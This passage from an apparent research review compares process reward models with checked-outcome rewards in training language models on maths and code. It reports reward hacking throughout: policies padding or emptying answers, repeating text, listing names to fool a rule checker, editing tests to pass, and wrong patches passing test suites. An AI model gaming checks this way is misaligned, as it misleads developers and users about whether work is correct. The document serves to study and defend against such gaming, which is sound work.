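Training on the PRM alone roughly tied with training on checked outcomes, and the runs that used the PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Training on both rewards came first on all three models. Its biggest lead, five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the least convincing because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 contest questions. The mix scored 82.5% on that set and checked outcomes scored 60.0%, a difference of nine questions. Without AMC23, all three trained versions of that model average between 45% and 46%. On the other two models, the lead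 is spread more evenly over the benchmarks.

The table also makes the PRM-only runs look better than they were, because it reports the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each run. At step 270 of 500 in PRM-only training, the share of right answers dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their PRM-only experiments and call it inevitable when the PRM is the only reward. DeepSeek uses the same word, and these runs support it better than DeepSeek's own evidence does. A developer who watched only the PRM's reward would have had no reason to stop at step 250. A small set of problems with known answers would be enough to spot the drop, but the developer would then need a checker.

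Late in training, PURE's policy failed in a similar way, answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so it can't distinguish a harmless opening from a complete answer. Policies do exploit the minimum rule, and two groups saw nearly the same failure with different PRMs and policies. PURE's policy took longer to fail, perhaps because it could already solve many of its problems, so real improvement also raised the reward for a while.

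Another failure came from how Cheng and colleagues computed the baseline, the group average they subtract from each answer's reward. One version penalised answers with more steps. Their code treats a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines, and the PRM scored each answer as one very long step. Averaging over tokens instead of steps removed the incentive.

The checker also failed in a run that used the mixed reward with the PRM's scores doubled. Training collapsed at step 365, a few updates after the checker began accepting long, highly repetitive answers. Cheng and colleagues tried counting those answers as wrong, but this didn't help much because the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed.

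### Whether a better PRM holds up

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, claim to have a step reward that stays stable without a checker. Their *conditional reward model* (CRM) estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at step t given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the whole solution of T steps is right is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

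and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). These rewards add up to log S(T), and since none of them is above zero, padding can't raise the total. The model learns from solutions labelled right or wrong, with the first wrong step marked. "Without ground truth" therefore describes only the later stage, in which the CRM trains the policy.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 maths problems with several rewards, including a checked outcome. The last column is the plain average of scores on the six benchmarks they report, and all figures are percentages.

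| Reward | 500 MATH problems | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE's minimum rule, PRM only | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| CRM only | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Checked outcome only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| CRM plus checked outcome | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

The CRM beat the checked outcome on all six benchmarks, the best published result for step scores alone among the four groups. Several of the margins are small, such as eight questions out of 500 on MATH and four out of 30 on AIME 2024. Adding the checker to the CRM lowered its AIME 2024 score by three questions, which suggests that much of these differences is noise.

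With the ordinary PRM, reward rose while accuracy fell, as usual, but here the policy exploited the reward by repeating itself. In one example it worked through an arithmetic sequence problem, then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over until the text became fragments. Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of their design prevents this. When they kept the CRM but used 1 − h(t) as the reward instead of its logarithm, the policy's answers became shorter and it scored 71.4% on the MATH problems. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores also failed, so the design seems to need both the conditional model and the logarithm.

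The CRM reward is justified by the potential-based shaping theorem, but the theorem's guarantee covers only rewards added to an original one. With the checker switched off, there is no original reward, and the policy maximises log S(T), where S(T) is a learned estimate of whether the whole solution is right. If the CRM overrates some kind of answer, the theorem does not prevent the policy from moving towards it.

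Since S(T) is a product of step scores, the formula also keeps the product rule's bias towards short answers. The policy in these runs didn't collapse into empty answers, so the CRM may have learned to give a high h to solutions that stop too early. Or the runs may have ended too soon to show a collapse, since PURE's runs also looked healthy for more than 200 steps.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes a PRM trained without any labels. It learned to mark each step of the solutions in PRM800K with a plus or a minus by predicting the marks to which a general-purpose language model assigned the highest probability. Policies gamed this PRM less often and less severely than one trained on the human labels for the same solutions, which they gamed quickly. Using it as the reward also gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 4% higher accuracy than training on checked outcomes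 did. Gadetsky and colleagues don't claim to have eliminated gaming, but if the result holds up, more trustworthy labels alone don't make a PRM harder to game.

In all three studies with a checked-outcome arm, the best PRM-only run roughly matched or beat that arm on accuracy. The disadvantage of PRMs appears when training continues, and only PURE's published runs are long enough to compare the two rewards clearly. Its PRM-only runs broke down, while its checked-outcome runs stayed stable.

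### Selecting and searching with a PRM

PRMs earned their reputation in *best-of-N selection* rather than in training. In this setup, a fixed policy writes N solutions and a reward model picks one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that a PRM beat an ORM at selecting solutions to maths problems and kept its lead up to large values of N.

The PRM from PURE is good at choosing among solutions. It reached 62.6% accuracy on MATH by choosing from 1,024 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 42.4% for a single solution and 57.4% for taking the most common answer. When the same PRM was the only reward, the policy was gaming it by training step 270.

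The Qwen PRM that led Tiwari and colleagues' policy to its one empty sentence shows the same contrast. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used it to choose among eight solutions to each problem in 23 sets of maths problems. Choosing by the last step's score gave 72.7% accuracy, and choosing by the minimum step score gave 72.2%, so the minimum rule did almost no harm in selection. Taking the most common answer gave 71.4%. Summing the step scores gave 67.6%, about five points lower than the other two scoring rules, whereas in PURE's training runs summing ruined the policy.

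Selecting from more samples does stop helping, though. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem, N, from 8 to 128 on the 500 MATH problems, an ordinary PRM's accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.6%. Meanwhile, the share of problems with at least one right solution among the samples rose from 73.8% to 90.2%. When there was a right solution to find, the PRM picked one 73% of the time at N = 8 and 61% of the time at N = 128. Extra samples bring in more right solutions but also more wrong ones that the PRM overrates, and here the two effects nearly cancelled. The CRM improved a little more, from 53.0% to 56.6%.

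*Search* uses the PRM earlier, on unfinished solutions. In beam search, the policy writes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and only the best few continue. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this with plain repeated sampling, with the same number of finished solutions for each. With one solution, PRM-guided search was more than 20 points ahead on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH.

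Their measure is *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one right solution. It favours repeated sampling, which gets full credit if any of its 32 solutions is right, although in practice someone would still have to choose one. Even so, the pattern is consistent with a PRM that discards good partial solutions. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used a related verifier, trained to predict whether a partial solution will end in a right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the policy had produced usable partial solutions and the verifier had discarded all of them.

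Cinquin and colleagues measured accuracy instead and found less damage. Beam search scored about 72%, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branches and rates each by the finished solutions it leads to, scored 71.2%. Neither beat best-of-8, though both generated far more text. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest PRM score, fell to 46.0%. The PRM's scores were also less reliable at earlier steps, where search relies on them most. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

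### Why selection presses less than training

Best-of-N selection limits how much a bad reward can affect the output, because it can only return an answer that appears among the N samples. If the policy writes a particular answer with probability p, best-of-N returns it with probability at most N·p. Suppose a policy's entire answer is "Thank you." once in 100,000 attempts, and the PRM always gives that answer the top score. Best-of-8 returns it in at most 0.008% of cases and best-of-1,024 in about 1%, so selection rarely exposes this serious flaw in the PRM.

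The KL divergence, the measure of distance behind Gao and colleagues' curves, gives the same picture. If no two answers tie, the distribution of the chosen answer differs from the policy's own by exactly

log N − (N − 1)/N

whatever the reward model prefers. That is 1.2 at N = 8 and 5.9 at N = 1,024. Their distance d is the square root, so using 128 times as many samples only moves d from 1.1 to 2.4.

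Training has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. PURE's runs drew 512 answers per step, or about 138,000 by step 270, so a one-in-100,000 answer would turn up once or twice by chance. If updates then kept doubling its probability, it would reach about two in three after sixteen doublings. Real updates are less regular, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model slows the growth. But such growth would explain why a PRM-only run can look normal for hundreds of steps and then fail suddenly.

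Search with a PRM falls between best-of-n selection and training on the PRM's scores. Choosing one of eight candidates at each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a particular solution by up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, compared with a factor of eight for best-of-8. The PRM's errors can therefore distort the result much more. But search doesn't change the policy, so a bad search spoils one answer without affecting the next problem.

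## How do models game answer checkers and test suites?

In the runs described so far, policies trained on checked outcomes mostly stayed stable. But checkers make mistakes too, and in PURE's mixed run the checker began accepting long, repetitive answers shortly before training collapsed. How much a mistake matters depends on what the policy can do with it. If a checker rejects a right answer because of its formatting, the policy can usually switch to another format. If an answer key has one wrong entry, the policy gets an unearned reward only on that problem. Tricks that pass on every problem and tests that the policy can edit are far more dangerous.

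### Answer matching mostly rejects right answers

An answer checker's *precision* is the share of the answers it accepts that are right, and its *recall* is the share of right answers that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi summarise a study in which rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

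Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and 500 are right. A checker with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.99 accepts 450 of the right answers and about five wrong ones, so it wrongly rejects about ten times as many answers as it wrongly accepts. Precision falls on hard problems, where right answers are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same checker's precision is about 0.67.

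In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) studied which correct answers checkers reject. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning and ran the rewrites through four widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Xin scored each checker only on the formats it is meant to handle, so the inputs differed slightly between checkers. The rejections often had trivial causes. With one popular library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Two settings of that library disagreed on half of the rewrites.

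A policy can learn to avoid triggering errors like these. If right answers earn 0 with a full stop and 1 without one, the policy learns to leave out the full stop. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. This kind of gaming is harmless, since the answers are right anyway, but the rejections still hurt training. In one comparison in the survey, a policy scored 51.8 after training with a checker's natural errors, and 54.5 when a small language model rechecked the rejected answers.

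Xin also found one error that rewards wrong answers. One of the four checkers accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it rejects 9,001 when the reference is 9,000 but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. In the test, it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The accepted answers made up 16% of all off-by-one answers, but that overall rate doesn't show the threshold.

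Xin did not train a policy, so the effect on one is a guess. A policy can't choose how large the right answer is, so it can earn this reward only on problems with large answers. On those problems, the reward doesn't discourage miscounting by one. When Egashira and colleagues trained on a checker that accepted anything within 10% of the truth, accuracy levelled off well below that of the clean run. A tolerance a thousand times tighter should lower accuracy much less.

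### Test suites mostly accept wrong code

Test suites can accept incorrect programs because they try only a few inputs, and a program can do anything on the rest.

This error occurred on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) in an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In this benchmark, a model writes a *patch* (a change to the code) and passes if the project's tests pass. The attacker was a language model instructed to pass the tests without fixing the bug. The usually quoted rate is 28.5%, which counts 14 tasks, but Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that on three of them the only patches that passed were the real fix.

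Rajan found this by running each passing patch and the project's own fix on the same inputs and comparing the results. A patch that behaves differently from the project's fix can still be correct, because a bug can have more than one good fix. The last column of the table therefore counts only tasks where the two differ on a case that the bug report describes.

| Attacker | Tasks where a differing patch passes | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug report |
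|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the real fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the real fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The bottom row is probably the closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the fix, but it is still a rough guide. The attacker was told to cheat, and a policy in training isn't. However, the attacker proposed at most three patches per task, and a policy in training gets many more attempts. The 49 tasks also come from only two projects.

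It is less clear how often models pass with wrong code when nobody asks them to. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker got wrong patches to pass on 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted in the ordinary way, Rajan confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Rajan calls this a lower bound, and language models made all the final judgements behind it, with no human labels. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, but it used different models and runs and a looser standard of proof.

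Wrong patches also reach training data. The developers of one open coding model fine-tuned it on about 5,000 example solutions selected because they passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these with the real fixes and judged 6.9% to be wrong, including one with a special case for the exact value that the test checks. In a second public set, the figure was 5.4%.

Adding tests can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the known wrong patches, 61.9% of those tests failed on the project's own fix. Training on these tests would replace false positives with false negatives.

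### What training does with leaky tests

A test suite that accepts wrong code doesn't necessarily produce a worse policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP dataset, after preregistering the main hypotheses. One arm got its reward from MBPP's own tests, about three per exercise, and the other from about 105 generated tests per exercise. The arms were otherwise identical, and Zhang ran each with five random seeds.

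After 400 steps, the policy trained with the leaky tests had collected 8.37 points more training reward. Zhang then used the larger suites to score exercises outside the training set, where this policy was 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 for the gap. So almost all of the extra reward was inflation. Two other model families gave similar results.

The experiment can't exclude a true deficit of up to 0.75 points. Both arms improved by only about two points on the held-out exercises, so a deficit of 0.75 would mean that the leak had eliminated about a third of the gain from training.

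Still, Zhang's explanation for the lack of damage is convincing as far as it goes. The policy already wrote wrong programs that pass before training, rather than learning to write them. The share of its accepted programs that were wrong was about the same at the start and end of training, and didn't grow when Zhang ran 800 steps. On the exercise that leaked the most reward, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on a single trick. The untrained models also produced most of the same wrong outputs.

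GRPO gives a wrong program that passes the tests the same advantage as a correct one in its group, as with the digit-cancelling answer to the tank problem. Wrong code gets all the credit only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass.

The larger suite was also imperfect. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty or used inputs that the exercise didn't allow.

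These experiments used small models and short exercises, and the leaks differed from one exercise to the next. The results therefore provide little evidence about a policy that can find one trick and use it everywhere.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker with that kind of gap in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Because a correct rule can be worded in many ways, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the problem and accepts it if it gives the right labels, rather than comparing it with a stored answer.

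An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, and some models wrote one. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but named particular cars, which amounts to the same list.

Helff and colleagues separated lists from rules by renaming all the trains and cars and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. The table covers the hardest 250 of their 1,000 problems. The second column is calculated from their reported accuracies, and the last column is the share of accepted answers that were lists.

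| Model | Real rules (approx.) | Lists | Lists as share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 125 | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 110 | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 58 | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 184 | 96% |

Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with checked rewards. Their counts partly support this. None of the models trained without such rewards ever produced a list, but two of the three OLMo models (open models from the Allen Institute for AI) had that training and never produced one either. Nor did GPT-5 mini at low effort. The researchers also presume how OpenAI's models were trained.

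Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renames the objects first. With the original checker, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. The copy trained with renaming showed almost no gap. The only difference between the copies was the checker, so the original checker caused the gaming, and a better checking program removed it without a learned judge.

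The table shows no simple trend with capability. GPT-5 nano, the weakest of the three GPT-5 models, used lists on most of the hard problems, apparently because it could rarely find the rule. The full GPT-5 solved half of them and almost never used lists. GPT-5 mini produced more lists the longer it reasoned, but it also found more real rules.

A model may game a checker when it can find the trick but can't do the task. More capable models are better at both, so whether they game checkers more or less often depends on how hard the task is compared with the trick. Rajan's attackers also got better at finding tricks, with Sonnet 5.5 getting through on more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4. If developers keep giving stronger models harder tasks, the good result for the full GPT-5 may not last.

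### When the policy can edit the tests

In the experiments above, the policy could only submit an answer, but a coding agent often works in the same files as its tests and can change the tests.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small arithmetic task of this kind, where the true answer is always easy to compute. They trained eight models with a reward for passing the tests. Two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the task, so the opportunity to cheat isn't enough to make a model cheat.

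Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating started close to zero but rose to between 80% and 90% of attempts in two of the six, both Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their performance on the real task fell. Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest throughout. The researchers also report that cheating carried over to programming tasks the models hadn't trained on, where a language model judged which solutions cheated.

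The cheating examples, fewer than 200 of them, were in the data because the researchers had taken the common shortcut of keeping every solution that passed the tests, including those that passed by cheating. Gupta and Joshi note that filtering by the true result instead removes the inherited cheating.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also trained a policy on this task, and the policy quickly exploited the tests. Adding a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations kept cheating very low and accuracy close to that of a policy trained on the true result, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. So adding a learned reward can make a checker harder to game, although policies usually game learned rewards.

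In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to game the tests in production coding environments also misbehaved more broadly. Chuyifei Zhang suggests that leaks like those in MBPP may not carry this risk, since a program that passes despite an honest mistake isn't cheating. That is plausible, but Zhang's experiment didn't test it.

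### When many problems share one exploit

Leaky tests had little effect on Zhang's policies, but exploiting editable tests came to dominate the behavior of two of Khalifa and colleagues' models. One possible reason, proposed in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), is that a trick spreads if it works on many problems.

They tested this on a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. It has about 100,000 parameters and multiplies single digits, with 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. On each problem, the checker accepts the right answer and one wrong answer, so its false-positive rate is the same in every run. The researchers varied only how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer, from a different one for each problem to a single one for all 64.

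Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. The table shows how that share changed, in percentage points.

| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (a standard optimiser), cautious step size | −10 | +3 |
| Adam, step size three times larger | −10 | +60 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10 | +66 |

When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced the error even though the checker rewarded it, but when problems shared a wrong answer, GRPO made it dominant. The +3 in the first row is an average over ten runs that varied widely, and in half of them the share of wrong answers ended below where it began. With Adam, the two largest step sizes amplified even the separate errors. The most reliable finding is therefore that wrong answers did better the more problems shared them, at every step size where training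 worked.

A simplified version of their argument explains this. Let V be the share of the policy's answers that the checker accepts, and u the share of problems that accept a particular wrong answer. Training credits an accepted answer with 1 − V and a rejected one with −V. If the policy writes the wrong answer equally often on every problem, and a change learned on one problem carries over equally to the rest, the overall push on that answer is proportional to

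u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

So the answer spreads if u, the share of problems that accept it, is larger than V, the policy's pass rate. With V = 0.4, an answer that 48 of the 64 problems accept gets a push of +0.35. An answer that only one problem accepts gets about −0.38, because it fails on the other 63. If the policy improves until V reaches 0.8, the push on the widely accepted answer turns slightly negative. An answer that every problem accepts has u = 1 and is never pushed down.

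The false-positive rate doesn't appear in the formula. The result depends on carry-over between problems, which happens because one set of parameters handles all of them. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the model, after which the number of problems sharing an error made no difference.

The same reasoning may explain why padding spreads. If a reward sums a PRM's step scores, and those scores are never negative, extra steps raise the reward on every problem. In that case, padding has u = 1 and is not penalized on any problem, whereas a wrong entry in one answer key has u close to zero.

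The direction of the comparison is probably right, but the experiment doesn't establish it because Li and colleagues didn't test padding. Their exploit is a single fixed two-digit string, whereas the words used for padding vary. The argument applies to padding only if learning to pad on one problem also makes the policy pad on others, which seems likely for such a uniform behavior.

A simpler explanation is that padding can earn reward more often. Among 8,000 training problems, a policy meets one wrong answer key once per pass through the data, while padding can earn reward in all 8,000 groups. Padding would therefore spread faster even if training on one problem never pushed down errors learned on another. Li and colleagues' account adds this push-down, which can make a local error rarer than it was before training.

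A trick that works everywhere may not spread. Egashira and colleagues planted triggers that worked on every problem, but the rare ones with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out.

If the account holds for large models, checkers have one advantage over PRMs. A PRM applies the same function to every problem, so a style it overrates is likely to earn extra reward on most of them, while an error in one answer key or one set of tests affects only that problem. But a fault in the checking program itself, such as accepting lists of names or letting the policy edit the tests, can be exploited in the same way on every task. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this is why leaky tests proved harmless and editable tests didn't, but nobody has measured u for either case.

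### What fuzzing catches before training

A developer can look for these errors before training begins. *Fuzzing* a program means feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to see where it fails. Ray (2026) applied this to checkers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. He generated answers that were wrong in known ways, ran them through a checker and a stricter version of it, and recorded every answer that only the original accepted.

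Ray deliberately put common bugs into three small checkers. The faulty maths checker, which took the first number it found as the answer, accepted 83% of the wrong answers. A checker for tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) accepted 87%, and a code checker 56%. The stricter versions accepted none. Most of the maths checker's improvement came from requiring a clearly marked final answer, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 83% to 23%. A tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search given only the reward needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the faulty maths checker accepted.

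Fuzzing finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to generate. Ray says that zero errors means zero on the generated cases, and the strict checkers had an advantage because the same person wrote the bugs, the tests and the repairs. For example, a fuzzer that changes answers by one but draws only small numbers would never reach 10,000, so it would miss Xin's off-by-one error and the checker would appear to have no errors.

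Different ways of testing graders also find different faults. Rajan audited the graders of a benchmark of scientific tasks, first with a language-model agent that spent up to an hour on each task trying to get a wrong result accepted. It failed on all 61. Rajan then damaged correct outputs for 40 of the tasks by rescaling them, adding noise or deleting values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including four that the agent had tried and failed to fool.

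Another limitation of fuzzing is that it counts errors without showing which ones a policy will make. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their checker that removed the same number of wrong acceptances, so an error count before training would not have distinguished them. One repair removed the wrong answer shared by all problems, and the other removed wrong answers specific to individual problems. After cautious training, accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. With a larger step size, the gap grew to 38 points.

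Sampling programs from the policy before training can help identify weak tests. Chuyifei Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and recorded how often a program that passed MBPP's tests failed the extra ones. This predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong code. On the flagged exercises, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the problem. But an audit like this covers only what the model writes at the time, and Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models hardly cheated when their reinforcement learning began. A developer would have to repeat the audit on the policy's answers during training.

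Even a thoroughly repaired benchmark can accept wrong patches. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks in the new version, once with access to the tests and once without, and wrong patches still passed on 23 of them.

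## Does the comparison change if the goal is sound reasoning and not only a right answer?

Fuzzing and audits can bring a checker closer to accepting only right answers. But if the gold reward were valid reasoning, even a checker that never misjudged an answer would be a poor proxy, because every right answer reached by bad steps, as in the digit-cancelling example, would be a false positive.

How often this happens depends on how hard the problems are. Let s be the share of a policy's solutions that are sound, and h the chance that an unsound solution ends in the right answer anyway. If sound solutions always end in the right answer, the share of accepted solutions that are unsound is

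(1 − s)h / (s + (1 − s)h)

With h = 0.1, this is 3% on easy problems (s = 0.75) and 47% on hard ones (s = 0.1), even though the checker is the same.

A checker never gives an unsound solution a higher reward than a sound one, but training on its rewards can still favour unsound methods if they reach the right answer more often. Suppose the policy derives the answer in half of its attempts and succeeds in 30% of those. In the other half, it skips the derivation and gives an answer it partly remembers, and it succeeds in 60% of those. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.45. Remembered answers earn 0.15 more than that on average and derivations 0.15 less, so training makes the policy skip the derivation more often.

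### Similar answers, different reasoning

In the standard early experiment on this, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model in two main ways. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so exact matching makes almost no mistakes. One version of the model imitated human-written solutions, which they count as process feedback because it covers every step. The other saw only five worked examples, then repeatedly wrote 96 solutions per problem and trained on those with the right answer.

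Human raters then read solutions with correct final answers from each version and looked for incorrect steps. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or an ORM selected one.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
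| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two versions got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained on outcomes made reasoning mistakes more often. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. In the second row, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, and only one rater found a mistake in another 23.8%. One faulty solution contained the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", followed by correct arithmetic, and it isn't clear how much that kind of mistake should matter to a designer.

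The gap also doesn't show that rewarding answers damages reasoning, since only the first version had learned from thousands of human solutions. When Uesato and colleagues trained that version further on its own right answers, its rate of faulty reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change small enough to be noise. This suggests the outcome reward mostly failed to remove bad reasoning that was already there.

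A learned reward did remove some of the faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model (an ORM) only on whether final answers were right, yet its step-by-step predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77%. They suspect that the network found it easier to spot a bad step than to work out the answer. Training the five-example version on the ORM's scores instead of on right answers cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, and wrong answers from 16.6% to 13.8%.

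A learned reward did better than a nearly perfect checker on both goals, but the policy had little opportunity to game it. Uesato and colleagues trained for five rounds, retrained the ORM after each one, and kept the best round. The PRM runs in which gaming became dominant lasted much longer and used a fixed reward model.

Uesato and colleagues also expect outcome rewards to work relatively well in mathematics, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Scoring each action separately removes that incentive, since an action earns nothing from its later effects. By the same logic, a coding agent that edits its tests would earn only the score for the edit, and nothing when the tests pass.

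This argument holds only if each step is rewarded solely by its own score. Uesato and colleagues met this condition in their PRM training by treating every step as a separate episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning and PURE's minimum rule both pass later rewards back to earlier steps, so most of the PRM runs described earlier lack this protection.

### How often right answers hide bad reasoning

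Competition problems give a policy more ways to reach a right answer through unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on checked outcomes and had it write four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways the solutions went wrong. Four PhD students then read the solutions and discarded any they couldn't judge. Human annotators found unsound reasoning behind 152 of the 403 right answers (38%).

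The published breakdown by type covers 131 cases:

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Jumping from confused work to the right result | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case | 18 |
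| Outcome irrelevance | Getting a sign wrong when the question asks for an absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are much more serious than others. A missing check for zero is a gap in otherwise reasonable work, but in a numerical coincidence or a Miracle Step, the reasoning didn't produce the answer. Those two types account for 43 of the 131 cases. A designer who wants to exclude only answers like these would put the checker's false-positive rate well below 38%.

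Mang and colleagues think that Miracle Steps come partly from memory. They had the policy answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues describe the link to memorisation as a correlation, and a policy might also narrow down the candidates from cues in the question. Either way, the policy can earn the reward without deriving the answer.

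Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the small policy's right answers had all rested on unsound reasoning, and asked four leading models of 2025 to solve each one once. Annotators found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't describe the models' usual work, because the problems invite bad reasoning. Some of o4-mini's solutions were so terse that the annotators struggled to judge them.

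### Rewarding the reasoning with a rubric

To reward sound reasoning, Mang and colleagues had Gemini write a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem and score sample solutions against it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores. This *rubric reward model* gives one score to a whole solution, as an ORM does, but bases it on the reasoning. They trained a second copy of the policy on this model's scores, keeping all other settings the same.

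After training on checked outcomes, 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems had at least one attempt out of 1,024 with both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini judged sound. After training on the rubric reward, the share was 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50.

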